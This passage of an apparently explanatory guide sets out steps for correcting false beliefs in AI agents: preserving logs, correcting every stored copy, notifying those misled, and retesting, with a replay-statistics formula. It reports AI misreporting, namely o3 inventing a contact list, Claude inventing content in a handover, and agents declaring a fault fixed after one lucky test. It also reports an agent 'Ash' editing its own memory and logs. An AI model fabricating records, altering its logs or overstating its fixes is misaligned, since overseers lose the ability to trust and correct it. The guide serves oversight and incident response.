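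2. **Preserve the logs before correcting anything.** This means copying the raw log, the memory store and any shared files. The step rests mainly on judgment, but Ash's case illustrates the risk, since it edited its own memory and daily logs when a researcher demanded it. Fortunately, its files had a version history that recorded what it had removed. Pausing an agent is also safer than deleting it. One owner shut down an agent that seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and only later learned that a person had been prompting it every few messages.

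3. **Correct every stored copy.** The operator should search the notes, the open conversation, shared files and other agents' memories for the false name or number. Links matter as well. Ash's memory contained a link to a set of rules that a researcher could secretly rewrite, and Ash passed the link on to another agent. Ash's surviving context is direct evidence that one missed copy can undo a correction. For the wording, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends naming the claim, keeping whatever was true, and stating what remains to be done and which record would confirm it. In the Village, the note might have read: "o3 said we had a list of 93 contacts. We never had one. The sign-up form is real but has had no responses. Check the form's response page before counting guests." A note like this is probably safer than a silent deletion, because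 an agent can work out the same false belief again from its past actions.

4. **Notify the people and agents it misled.** Those who could still lose money or time come first, such as customers who might pay into an invented account. This step is a judgment about what the operator owes them. A person should write the message from the log, because the agent may invent something new, as Claude did in its handover document for therealjhuber.

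5. **Test whether the false belief comes back.** One successful check is weak evidence. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents had to repair a database that an outside process broke again about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs the agent reported the fault as fixed, each time after a single test that happened to succeed between two breakdowns. It seems wise to check a corrected agent again after its next memory consolidation and in a new session, although that timing is a judgment.

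If the operator can replay the session with the fix in place, statistics gives a rough idea of how much a clean result is worth. After *n* runs without the invention, the upper end of a 95% interval for its true rate is about

3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

After twenty clean runs, the agent could still be inventing the fact in as many as 16% of runs, and after a hundred, in nearly 4%. The original rate also matters, because if the agent invented the fact in only one run out of a hundred before the fix, twenty runs would all come out clean about 82% of the time even if the fix did nothing.
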